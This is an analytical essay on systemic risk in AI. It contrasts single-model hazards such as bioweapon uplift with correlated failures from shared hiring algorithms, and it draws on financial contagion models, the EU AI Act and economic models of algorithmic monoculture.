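# Systemic risk in AI: correlated failure across many systems versus severe hazard from a single model

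## Two meanings of systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down, rather than one of its parts. The term comes from finance, where economists use it for crises in which many institutions fail together, either because they owe each other money or because the same shock hits them all. The European Union's 2024 AI Act uses the term for dangers that come with the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

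Legal scholars have noted that these two meanings differ. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, describes the Act's usage as a departure from finance, where systemic risk arises among connected institutions. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that defining systemic risk only by the capabilities of single models contradicts decades of research on how the parts of a system interact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, uses the term in a third way. It lists biological weapons under "malicious use", while its "systemic risks" heading covers effects on jobs and human autonomy.

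In AI, "systemic risk" refers to two main dangers, which this report names separately. *Model-level hazard* is severe harm that one model could cause or enable through its own capabilities, even if few people use it. *Correlated ecosystem risk* is the risk that many AI systems, or their users, fail together because they are linked or share a model, data or supplier.

### The weapons example and the hiring example

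In the weapons example, a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) gives a few malicious users serious help towards a biological weapon. Wide use of the model raises the odds that somebody malicious is among its users, but one group with one working weapon is enough for a catastrophe, even if nobody else uses the model. The pathogen might well spread from person to person, but the harm doesn't require a second AI system to fail or any link between AI systems.

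How close real models are to this has changed quickly. In 2025 several companies released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The largest public trial from that period, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found little effect. It gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and half also had the frontier models of the day. Four people (5.2%) in the group with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without. With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real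 difference. A later pooled analysis of all the tasks pointed to a modest benefit of about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

That result is now mostly out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' transcripts and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. After testing its model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of its higher threshold, which concerns the rare expertise needed for novel weapons. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations, a precaution that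 suits a danger that depends more on who the users are than on how many there are. Novices are not the only concern. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026).

The hiring example involves an ordinary older model that screens job applicants for most large employers and wrongly rejects the same people at each one. If only one employer used it, a good applicant it rejected could apply elsewhere. The errors become serious only because so many employers use the same model.

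The example and much of its vocabulary come from *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022). *Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. *Outcome homogenization*, which may follow, means that the same people get the same result, usually a bad one, from every system they meet. Large employers buy from the same few vendors. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest US companies by revenue, used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue.

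This can happen even if the employers have no dealings with each other. Their dependence on one model is a *common exposure*, so a flaw in the model affects them all. *Contagion* is failure that spreads from one part of a system to another through a link between them. The hiring example would also involve contagion if, for instance, employers could see each other's rejections and counted them against the applicant.

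### The arithmetic of correlated failure

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and a good applicant applies to all ten. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If the employers share one model that gives the same result every time, they all make the same decision, so the chance that all ten reject her is one in ten.

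In both cases, a good applicant receives one wrong rejection on average (ten employers times 10%). An auditor who checked the employers one at a time would find a 10% error rate at each and could not tell the two cases apart. The difference shows only when the auditor follows the same person from employer to employer. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a measure in 2022 that does this. It divides the observed share of applicants rejected by every employer by the share that independent errors would produce. A value of 1 means that such rejections are no more common than chance would predict. With a fully shared model in the example, the value is one billion.

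Most real cases will lie somewhere between independence and a fully shared model. Let p be the chance that any one employer wrongly rejects a good applicant, n the number of employers, and r the correlation between the failures of any two of them. Score each employer 1 for a wrong rejection and 0 otherwise. Each score then has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of scores has covariance r × p(1 − p). The share of employers that fail is the sum of the scores divided by n. Its variance therefore adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances and divides the total by n², which gives:

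Variance of the share of failures = p(1 − p)[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r]

For p = 0.1 and n = 10 the results are as follows.

| Correlation r | Variance of the share of failures | Standard deviation, in employers out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 × 0.10 = 0.009 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 × 0.55 = 0.0495 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.09 × 1.00 = 0.09 | 3.0 |

The average share of failures stays at 10% in every row, but the spread around it grows with r. At r = 0 most good applicants get zero, one or two wrong rejections, while at r = 1 they get either none or ten. Adding employers doesn't remove the spread caused by correlation, because as n grows, the 1/n part of the formula shrinks towards zero but the part with r stays. A thousand independent employers would bring the variance down to 0.00009, whereas at r = 0.5 no number of employers can bring it below 0.045.

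The same r, and therefore the same variance, is compatible with quite different chances of total rejection. In one case, the ten employers share a single verdict on a random half of applicants and decide independently on the other half. Then r is 0.5, and one good applicant in twenty is rejected by all ten. In another case, the employers always decide independently, but some applicants are much easier to misjudge than others. If each applicant's chance of being misjudged follows a beta distribution (a standard curve for probabilities) with the same mean and the same r, about one good applicant in 76 is rejected by all ten. Both figures are over a hundred million times the figure for independent errors, but the first is almost four times the second, so a measured correlation is only a rough guide to the worst case.

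The calculation in the example lets every employer accept anyone who scores above a fixed bar, which raises a serious objection to using it as evidence about unemployment. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves exactly as many people jobless as a variety of algorithms would. After the first firm hires its top-ranked candidate, the second firm hires the runner-up, even though both use the same ranking. With fixed bars, more people are hired under varied algorithms only because the set-up creates more jobs. This objection seems right. The arithmetic shows that wrong rejections fall repeatedly on the same people at the screening stage, but not that fewer people find work overall.

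Real hiring data show the same pattern as the example, though less starkly. Bommasani and colleagues obtained four million applications to 156 employers, all screened by models from one vendor, pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten. The average rejection rate per position was 41.8%, and ten independent decisions at that rate would reject about one person in 6,000 from every position (a rough comparison, since rates vary between positions). Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about twenty people, but rejections from every position also exceeded chance among people who applied to fewer. The data include no outside measure of how good the applicants were, so nobody can say how many of these rejections were wrong, and the hiring example's premise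 that applicants are wrongly rejected remains an assumption.

### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act divides general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products, into two classes. Every *provider* (a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market) must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (here, *systemic-risk models*), must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Carey criticises the lack of grades between the two classes as a break with the Act's usual practice of matching duties to the degree of risk.

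The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has *high-impact capabilities*, which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate a model itself. In summary, the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to these capabilities that significantly affects the EU market, through the models' reach or their harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the *value chain*, which runs from a model's provider through the firms that build on it to the people who use their products.

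A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets providers show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic-risk models and names four risks that every signatory must assess, including weapons of the kind in the first example. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to demand information, evaluate models, fine companies up to 3% of their global annual turnover and have models withdrawn.

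The ordinary older model in the hiring example would probably fall under a different part of the Act. Bommasani and colleagues think that hiring tools like those of pymetrics likely count as "high-risk AI systems", a category that depends on what a system is used for rather than how capable it is. A package of amendments postponed those rules until 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

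### What each kind of evidence can settle

Whether correlated AI failure is real is an empirical question that depends in large part on the size of r. Researchers can use formal models to derive what follows from a given r and to expose hidden assumptions, such as the number of jobs, but they have to measure r itself. They can do this by giving many AI systems the same tasks and counting the errors they share, or by studying records of deployed systems. Experiments allow more control but may not resemble real use, while records often leave the cause unclear, since ten careful human recruiters might also have turned down the same weak applicant.

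The scope of the law is a separate question, and the evidence for it is the text of the Act, its drafting history, and the conduct of the AI Office and the providers. A high measured r would not by itself bring correlated failure under the Act's rules on systemic risk, and a legal definition centred on capabilities is no evidence that r is low. Expert judgement carries most weight where measurement is hardest, as with a weapon that nobody has yet built, but it is evidence only of what informed people expect, and they may be wrong.

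## Models of how failure spreads in finance

Economists have studied linked bank failures for decades, but they still define systemic risk in different ways. In *What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?*, Kaufman and Scott (2003) start with the usual idea of a system-wide breakdown and add that it can be recognised by "comovements (correlation) among most or all the parts". Their definition applies when banks fail together, whatever the reason.

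Kaufman and Scott found three explanations of systemic risk in the literature. In the first, a big shock, such as a depression, hits nearly every bank at once. In a chain reaction, one bank's default causes the banks that lent to it to default too. In a common shock, one bank's losses lead people to reassess banks with similar holdings and withdraw their money before they know which ones are sound. The Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* calls Kaufman and Scott's definition of systemic risk probably the best to date but finds its term "breakdown" vague. For example, it is hard to say whether the run on the British bank Northern Rock meant that the whole system was at risk of a breakdown.

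Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, puts more emphasis on the order of events. He compared existing definitions and found that they shared only a trigger event followed by a chain of bad economic consequences. In his own working definition, a shock sets off a chain of failures among markets or institutions, or a chain of significant losses to financial institutions, which makes capital more expensive or harder to obtain. He excludes downturns caused by normal market swings.

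The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system as a whole. Article 2(c) defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the real economy and the EU's internal market. This definition doesn't specify a mechanism, so it covers both chain reactions and common shocks. The AI Act's definition, by contrast, is based on a model's capabilities.

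Whether an AI failure counts as systemic depends on the definition. If many employers share a flawed hiring model, their errors are correlated in the way Kaufman and Scott look for, but it is doubtful that the labour market has broken down. The errors also don't form the kind of chain Schwarcz describes, because no employer's mistake causes another's.

### Five sources of systemic risk

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report from the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee, sorts the sources of systemic risk in finance into five categories: liquidity mismatch, common exposure, interconnectedness, lack of substitutes and leverage.

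Banks have a liquidity mismatch because they fund long-term loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. Deposit insurance normally lets customers ignore the health of their bank. If something makes them doubt that their money is safe, they rush to withdraw it, and the bank can't turn its loans into cash fast enough to pay them. A run on one bank can quickly spread to others.

Leverage means funding a business mostly with debt. A bank that has 100 in assets, 5 of it funded with its own money, becomes insolvent if those assets lose just over 5% of their value. When leveraged firms suffer losses, they all try to sell assets at the same time, which pushes prices down and causes further losses. In a boom, rising prices make borrowing easier, and the borrowing pushes prices up further.

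A lack of substitutes is dangerous when a critical service has very few suppliers. Examples are Visa and Mastercard in retail payments, and the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers in some derivatives markets. Interconnectedness is the web of loans and contracts between institutions, which can be so complex that nobody sees all of it.

In banking, a common exposure might be to a wave of mortgage defaults. Cecchetti and colleagues compare banks in this position to a biological system without diversity, which one change in climate can destroy. They point out that common exposure can exist with or without links between the institutions. Ten banks might all be exposed to one frail firm through contracts, some of them unknowingly because they deal with it only through another firm. Or the ten banks might own similar mortgages and have no dealings with each other. In an intermediate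 case, one bank sells its mortgages in a hurry and the price falls, so every other owner loses money even though none of them owes another anything. A supervisor with a complete record of who owes what to whom would see the contracts that lead to the frail firm, but would miss both the similar mortgages and the effect of the hurried sale.

### A chain, a hub and a shared asset

Suppose twenty banks are in a line, and each has borrowed 10 from the next. A bank that fails repays only 40% of its debt, so its lender loses 6. Bank 1 fails because of bad loans. Whether the failure spreads depends on the other banks' *equity*, the owners' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before its creditors lose anything.

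With loans of 10 and a recovery of 40%, a lender loses 6 when its borrower fails. If every bank has equity of 5, this loss makes bank 2 insolvent. Bank 2 then repays bank 3 only 4, and so on until all twenty banks have failed. If every bank has equity of 7, bank 2 still has 1 left after its loss, so it repays bank 3 in full and the failure stops there. In general, failure spreads when the loss on the loan is larger than the lender's equity, so in this example a small difference in equity on either side of 6 determines whether one bank fails or all twenty do.

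This result depends heavily on the fixed recovery of 40%. Bank 2 lost 6 and had equity of 5, so it is short by only 1. If its other assets kept their value and bank 3 was its only creditor, bank 3 would get back 9 out of 10 and survive easily. The failure reaches the last bank in the line only if each bankruptcy destroys further value, for example through hurried sales and legal costs.

Cecchetti and colleagues contrast a chain with a hub and spokes. Suppose one bank, the hub, has borrowed 10 from each of the other nineteen, the spokes, which have no loans to each other. When the hub fails, every spoke loses 6 at once. Suppose instead that there are no loans between banks and each bank holds 10 of the same mortgage bonds. When the bonds lose 60% of their value, every bank again loses 6. The table gives the number of failures in each case.

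| Set-up | Every bank has equity of 5 | One bank has equity of 7, the rest 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 20 fail, one after another | 10 fail, if the strong bank is eleventh in line |
| Hub and spokes | 20 fail, the hub first and then all the spokes | 19 fail, if the strong bank is a spoke |
| Shared bonds, no loans between banks | 20 fail at once | 19 fail |

A strong bank in the chain protects every bank behind it, while a strong spoke or a strong owner of the bonds saves only itself. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore class the simple hub as both common exposure and interconnectedness. A ban on loans between banks would stop the failure in the chain and the hub, but would not help banks that own the same bonds.

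Real banks lend to several others, so the pattern of links matters. *Financial Contagion* (Allen and Gale, 2000) models regions whose depositors need cash at different times. Banks hold claims on banks in other regions, so that a region short of cash can draw on one with a surplus. This works well as long as the total need for cash is certain, but an unexpected need in one region, even a small one, can spread through these claims to the whole economy. Allen and Gale found that the system is more robust when every region has claims on every other than when some of these links are missing.

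For example, suppose four banks each have equity of 5 and owe 10 to the others, and one fails, leaving 6 of its debt unpaid. If the banks form a ring, in which each owes everything to a single neighbour, the neighbour loses 6 and fails, and the failure spreads around the whole ring. If each bank instead owes a third of its debt to each of the others, the three lenders lose 2 each and survive.

Sharing the loss widely helps only while the shares are small. If each bank owes 30 in total, the three lenders lose 6 each, and all four banks fail. With debts of that size, the banks would do better in two separate pairs, because the failing bank would bring down its partner but not the other pair. *Financial Contagion Revisited* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which fully connected networks withstand small shocks better than incomplete ones but are more likely to fail entirely under large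 shocks.

### How often bank failures run in chains

Records of real banks give some idea of how likely a chain reaction is. Kaufman and Scott give the example of Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, which failed in 1984. Nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The federal deposit insurer protected all the creditors, so none of these banks lost anything, but the staff of a congressional committee calculated what the banks would have lost without that protection. If they had recovered 40% of their money, the same figure as in the chain above, 27 banks would have lost more than their capital, and another 56 would have lost at least half of it. If they had recovered 90%, still worse than the real outcome, none would have become insolvent.

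Furfine, whom Kaufman and Scott also cite, simulated bank failures using data on loans between US banks in early 1998. Even if creditors lost 40% of their money, the failure of the largest borrower would have made only two to six other banks insolvent. Most banks in both studies were like the banks with equity of 7, apparently because they had kept their loans to any one bank small relative to their capital. Kaufman and Scott conclude that common shocks are more frequent than chain reactions, and that trouble at one US bank spreads almost exclusively to banks with similar holdings.

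Kaufman and Scott's reading of the record is open to dispute. Schwarcz cites Richardson, who attributes between a third and a half of bank failures in the Great Depression to contagion and chains of illiquidity, but he also cites Calomiris and Mason, who blame the banks' own weaknesses. Kaufman and Scott also wrote before the crisis of 2007–2009. In a later policy note, Cecchetti and colleagues describe how the insurer AIG had built up common exposures and links across the financial system that even its trading partners mostly couldn't see. When AIG ran into difficulty in 2008, those partners rushed to close their positions.

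Rescues also make the record hard to interpret. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management came close to default. As Schwarcz recounts, the Federal Reserve feared that the fund's trading partners would all sell at once and that some markets would stop working for days, so it brokered a settlement of the fund's debts. Nobody knows how far the failure would have spread without it. The shortage of chain reactions in the record therefore partly reflects rescues, though the calculation for Continental Illinois suggests that few further failures would have followed in that case even without one.

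### Why safer banks can make a more dangerous system

If common shocks cause most of the damage, banks' assets matter as much as their debts to each other. In *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) studied how the mix of assets that suits each bank conflicts with the mix across banks that suits the system. A bank that spreads its money over several assets lowers its own chance of failure. But if many banks spread their money in similar ways, the chance that several fail together can rise.

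A hypothetical example has two banks and two assets. Each bank has 100 to invest and equity of 8. In any year, each asset has a 90% chance of losing nothing, an 8% chance of losing 10% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 60%. The two assets' losses are independent.

Suppose first that the banks specialise, each putting all its money into a different asset. Each bank fails whenever its asset loses anything, which happens in 10% of years. Both fail in 1% of years (0.1 × 0.1).

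Now suppose each bank puts half its money into each asset. If one asset loses a tenth of its value and the other loses nothing, a bank loses only 5 and survives. It fails if either asset loses 60%, or if both lose a tenth. The chance of failure is 1 − 0.81 − 0.144, or 4.6%. Each bank has more than halved its risk. But the banks now hold the same assets, so they always fail together, and the chance of a double failure has risen from 1% to 4.6%.

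Which arrangement is better depends on how fast the damage grows with the number of failures. If two failures did exactly twice the damage of one, diversifying would be better, because it cuts the expected number of failures per year from 0.2 to 0.092. Diversifying stops being better once a double failure does more than five times the damage of a single one. Beale and colleagues argue that economic disruption tends to grow disproportionately as more banks fail at once, although the size of that effect is an empirical question that an example can't answer.

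The conflict can sometimes be avoided. With four such assets, one bank could split its money between the first two and the other bank between the last two. Each would still fail in 4.6% of years, but both would fail together in only about 0.2%. Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators could reward this kind of "diverse diversification". In their models, the expected cost of multiple failures depends largely on how much risk the banks take and how much they differ from each other.

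A supervisor examining each bank separately would approve of the even split, because each bank's risk fell from 10% to 4.6%. The problem is visible only when both banks are examined together. Haldane and May write in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* that the financial instruments invented before the crisis were meant to improve returns for single institutions at seemingly minimal risk, and that essentially nobody considered their effect on the stability of the whole system. The banks themselves had little reason to consider it. Schwarcz compares the problem to an overgrazed common pasture, because a bank that takes less risk bears the cost alone while everyone shares the benefit.

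The EU made the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) responsible for monitoring the financial system as a whole. Under its regulation, the ESRB must collect information from across that system, rank systemic risks, and issue warnings and recommendations. Anabtawi and Schwarcz (2011) argued that the wider reforms after the crisis still lacked a theory of how systemic risk spreads.

### How regulators score systemically important banks

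Financial regulators look at individual banks as well as the whole system, so the contrast with AI law, which focuses mainly on single models, is only partial. They name some banks as systemically important because the failure of a very large or closely connected bank could threaten everyone else. *Systemic risk prevention policies targeting systemically important banks* describes these as the "too-big-to-fail" and "too-interconnected-to-fail" views.

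The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, scores the world's largest banks in five equally weighted categories:

- size
- links with other financial institutions
- substitutability, which covers services such as payments that other firms would struggle to take over
- complexity, which includes derivatives and assets that are hard to value
- activity across borders

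For each indicator in a category, the committee divides the bank's figure by the total for all banks in its sample. A bank with 3% of total size, 4% of the links, 2% of the services that are hard to replace, 1% of the complexity and 2% of the cross-border activity would have an average share of 2.4%, which gives a score of 240 basis points (hundredths of a percent). Banks that score 130 or more count as systemically important and must hold extra equity, from 1% of their risk-weighted assets in the lowest band to 3.5% in the highest. A score of 240 falls in the second band, which requires 1.5%.

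The score measures how much harm a bank's failure would do to others, not how likely the bank is to fail. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations is instead a proxy for a model's capabilities and does not account for how many firms depend on it. A modest model that half of all banks rely on can therefore fall below the threshold even if a more powerful model with few users exceeds it.

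The bank score is also incomplete because it doesn't measure whether banks hold the same assets. Fifty banks that each had a 1% share in every category would score 100 each, and none would count as systemically important even if all fifty owned the same bonds. Schwarcz similarly argues that the size that matters for hedge funds may be that of one large fund or the combined size of many funds with the same investment strategy.

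### Applying the theory to AI

Cecchetti and colleagues list eleven features of current AI and two possible future ones, and mark which of the five sources of systemic risk each could create or worsen. The difficulty of monitoring AI affects all five, while model uniformity and supplier concentration each affect four. Cecchetti and colleagues note that these counts don't measure danger, because a feature that affects two sources could do more harm than one that affects four.

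Model uniformity is the closest match to the shared bonds in the example. If many institutions use the same AI model or data source, a flaw or a corrupt update could make them all fail at once. Cecchetti and colleagues note that traditional stress tests, which work from tables of loans between banks, don't capture this risk well. Even without a flaw, similar models may lead banks to take similar positions and react in the same way to bad news, and leverage would magnify the effect of their selling together.

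Discovering a flaw in a shared model could also do damage. If one bank announced that its credit model had been misjudging borrowers, investors might abandon every bank that used the same model, even those with sound loans. This is the common shock that Kaufman and Scott describe, and it requires no loans between the banks. Cecchetti and colleagues cite evidence that people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a human's, which would make such a run more likely.

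This tendency predates AI. Risk managers learned the same theory from the same textbooks, and according to the report, the top four suppliers of financial risk-management systems together hold more than 50% of the market. AI may strengthen the tendency for the reason Beale and colleagues give about assets. Each bank that switches to the most accurate model available makes fewer errors, but its remaining errors are more likely to be shared by its competitors.

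Supplier concentration is a separate problem from shared errors, although the two often occur together. Thousands of companies use AI built on models from a handful of suppliers, because these models cost so much to develop. Each such supplier is a hub, and if it suffers a software fault or a ransomware attack, its customers may find it slow and expensive to switch. An outage at one supplier would stop all its customers, even those using quite different models. Models from competing suppliers could still make the same mistakes, and these shared errors are harder to notice than outages. Openly available models would reduce the concentration, but Cecchetti and colleagues worry that such models could escape oversight.

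The authors would mostly adjust existing policy tools, such as capital and liquidity requirements and the circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. They think supplier concentration and model uniformity may require changes beyond the current rules for banks, although the EU already has rules on critical technology suppliers to financial firms.

The list also includes malicious use, such as AI-assisted attacks on payment systems, and a possible future loss of human control over AI. The financial theory applies to these model-level hazards too, because in the chain example it made no difference why bank 1 failed. A cyberattack made possible by one very capable model could start the same sequence as a bad loan. The model's capabilities would affect how likely the first failure was, and the structure of the financial system would affect how far it spread.

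Cecchetti and colleagues call their list speculative, and the data on how banks use AI are thin and old. In a survey of 85 EU banks from spring 2023, most were neither using AI nor planning to in the short term, and very few used language models. The authors warn that these results are unlikely to describe banks' use of AI in late 2025. A survey of how many banks use AI also doesn't show how many use the same model for the same decision.

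The congressional staff could calculate that 27 banks would have failed with Continental Illinois because they knew each bank's exposure to Continental and its capital. The equivalent for AI would be a record of which decisions depend on which model and how many wrong answers each firm could absorb, through human checks or a backup system, before serious harm. No such record seems to exist for the financial sector.

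Even a complete record of that kind would not show how closely the errors of different firms' AI systems are correlated. A shared supplier doesn't guarantee a high correlation, since a language model can answer the same question differently at different times. One way to measure how similarly AI systems behave is to have them trade in simulated markets.

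## Models of many decision-makers sharing one algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that employers that share a hiring algorithm can end up with worse staff even when nothing unusual happens, because they compete for the same people. Banks that own the same bonds, by contrast, suffer together only when the bonds lose value.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. A firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement, which makes random errors, or by an algorithm, which makes fewer errors but gives both firms the same list. A firm chosen at random hires the top candidate on its list, and then the other firm hires the highest remaining candidate on its own. Candidates accept any offer. Social welfare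 is the total value of the two hires.

### A small case with numbers

Suppose one candidate is strong and two are equally weak. A firm using its own judgement ranks the strong candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 55% of the time, second 25% and last 20%.

If both firms use their own judgement, the first to choose hires the strong candidate 50% of the time and a weak one otherwise. If the first firm hires a weak candidate, the second hires the strong one when its list ranks them first (50%) or second behind the weak candidate already hired (half of 30%), which makes 65%. One of the two firms therefore hires the strong candidate 50% + 50% × 65% = 82.5% of the time. If both use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on the same list, so one of them hires the strong candidate 55% + 25% = 80% of the time.

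| Firm A uses | Firm B uses | A hires the strong candidate | B hires the strong candidate | One of them does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | Own judgement | 41.3% | 41.3% | 82.5% |
| Algorithm | Own judgement | 44.4% | 39.6% | 84% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whether its rival goes without it (44.4% against 41.3%) or uses it (40% against 39.6%). So both adopt it and end up worse off than if neither had. The second firm to adopt it gains only 0.4 percentage points and lowers its rival's result by 4.4.

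Using the algorithm helps a firm that hires first, raising its chance of a good hire from 50% to 55%, but hurts a firm that hires second after a rival has used the same list. When the algorithm's first choice was a mistake, its second choice is the strong candidate only 56% of the time (25 out of 45), compared with 65% for a fresh judgement. But a firm has to pick its method before it knows its turn, and the gain from using the algorithm when going first is slightly larger than the loss from using it when going second.

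### How large the loss can be

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version under two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list must still be worth more on average than the second name on that list. Second, a firm choosing second must do better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Then, however good the firms' own judgement is, there is some more accurate algorithm that both will adopt even though they would hire better people without it.

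The theorem doesn't cover every more accurate algorithm. In the small case, a shared algorithm that ranked the strong candidate first 60% of the time and second 25% would get that candidate hired 85% of the time, which beats independent judgement. The theorem's conditions can also fail. They always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair it puts in the wrong order, but in Plackett–Luce, another standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. With 15 candidates and certain kinds of error, a firm can even do better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate list of its own.

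Kleinberg and Raghavan give figures for two cases, and the losses are small in both. With three candidates, total welfare is about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's hire has an expected value of 0.551 instead of 0.552. The losses can be much larger if some workers cost more in wages than they produce. In some constructed cases of this kind, the best possible total welfare is positive, but total welfare is negative when both firms use the algorithm.

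Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, if no hire has negative value, the *price of anarchy* is at most 2 for any number of firms and any number of shared or private sources of advice. The price of anarchy is the best possible total welfare divided by the worst total that can result when every firm chooses what is best for itself. In the small case, it is 84/80, or 1.05.

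The proof compares the value of the firms' actual hires with that of the best arrangement. If at least half the value in the best arrangement comes from candidates whom other firms have already hired by the time a firm's turn comes, then the actual hires include those candidates and are worth at least half the best total. Otherwise, at least half the value is still available when each firm's turn comes, and a firm could on average get its share by switching to the advice it would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms' actual hires must already be worth at least that much.

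The limit of 2 can't be improved in general. For example, many firms might hire from a huge pool with one excellent candidate, one nearly as good and the rest worthless. One shared algorithm always finds the excellent candidate but ranks everyone else at random. If every firm uses it, one firm gets the excellent candidate and the others almost certainly get nobody useful. Another available algorithm would have led them to both good candidates.

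The proof also assumes that a ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, which may not hold if the advice is biased. If the wrong order can be up to 25% more likely than the right one, the limit rises from 2 to about 2.56, and with arbitrarily bad advice the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. That seems fair for the cases with known numbers, but a guarantee of half the possible value is weak reassurance by itself.

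### Who gains in a large market

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, study a market in which many applicants, with their own preferences among firms, compete for a smaller number of jobs. Each firm sees an applicant's true value plus a random error. The error for a given applicant is the same at every firm if the firms share an algorithm, and is drawn separately for each firm if they judge independently.

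The outcome is a *stable matching*, where no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to what they have. In this model, every firm sets the same bar, at the level that exactly fills its jobs, and each applicant joins their favourite among the firms whose bar they clear.

In an example with 1,000 applicants and 25 firms with 20 jobs each, true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and errors evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. Under the model, the bar is 0.5 with a shared algorithm and about 0.96 with independent judgement. It is higher with independent judgement because applicants get 25 separate scores and so have 25 chances to clear it. The table shows the resulting chances for applicants at three levels of true value.

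| Applicant's percentile | Gets a job, shared algorithm | Gets a job, independent judgement | Gets first choice, shared algorithm | Gets first choice, independent judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30th | 30% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 60th | 60% | 98% | 60% | 14% |
| 90th | 90% | almost 100% | 90% | 44% |

Firms do worse with the shared algorithm. About 125 of the 500 jobs go to applicants from the bottom half, compared with about 14 under independent judgement. With independent scores, an applicant gets a job if the best of their 25 scores clears the bar. Nearly everyone's best score includes an error of close to 0.5 in their favour, so applicants are ranked mostly by true value. Peng and Garg prove that hiring becomes almost perfect as the number of independent firms grows, provided very large errors are rare enough. This holds even if each firm's judgement is much less accurate than the shared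 algorithm.

Applicants who find work do better with the shared algorithm, because anyone accepted by one firm is accepted by all and can take their first choice. An applicant at the 60th percentile has to weigh a good chance of the best job under a shared algorithm against near certainty of some job under separate ones. Weak applicants gain from sharing, because a lucky error gets them accepted everywhere.

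Sharing an algorithm also helps people who can't afford many applications. An extra application adds nothing under a shared algorithm, whereas under independent judgement it is another chance of a lucky score. Peng and Garg note that in US college admissions, students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

### The moral argument about being rejected everywhere

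In this example, 500 people go without a job under either arrangement, so Peng and Garg reach the same conclusion as Hedden and Raghavan, that sharing an algorithm doesn't shut out more people overall. But more of the people shut out are strong applicants when the algorithm is shared.

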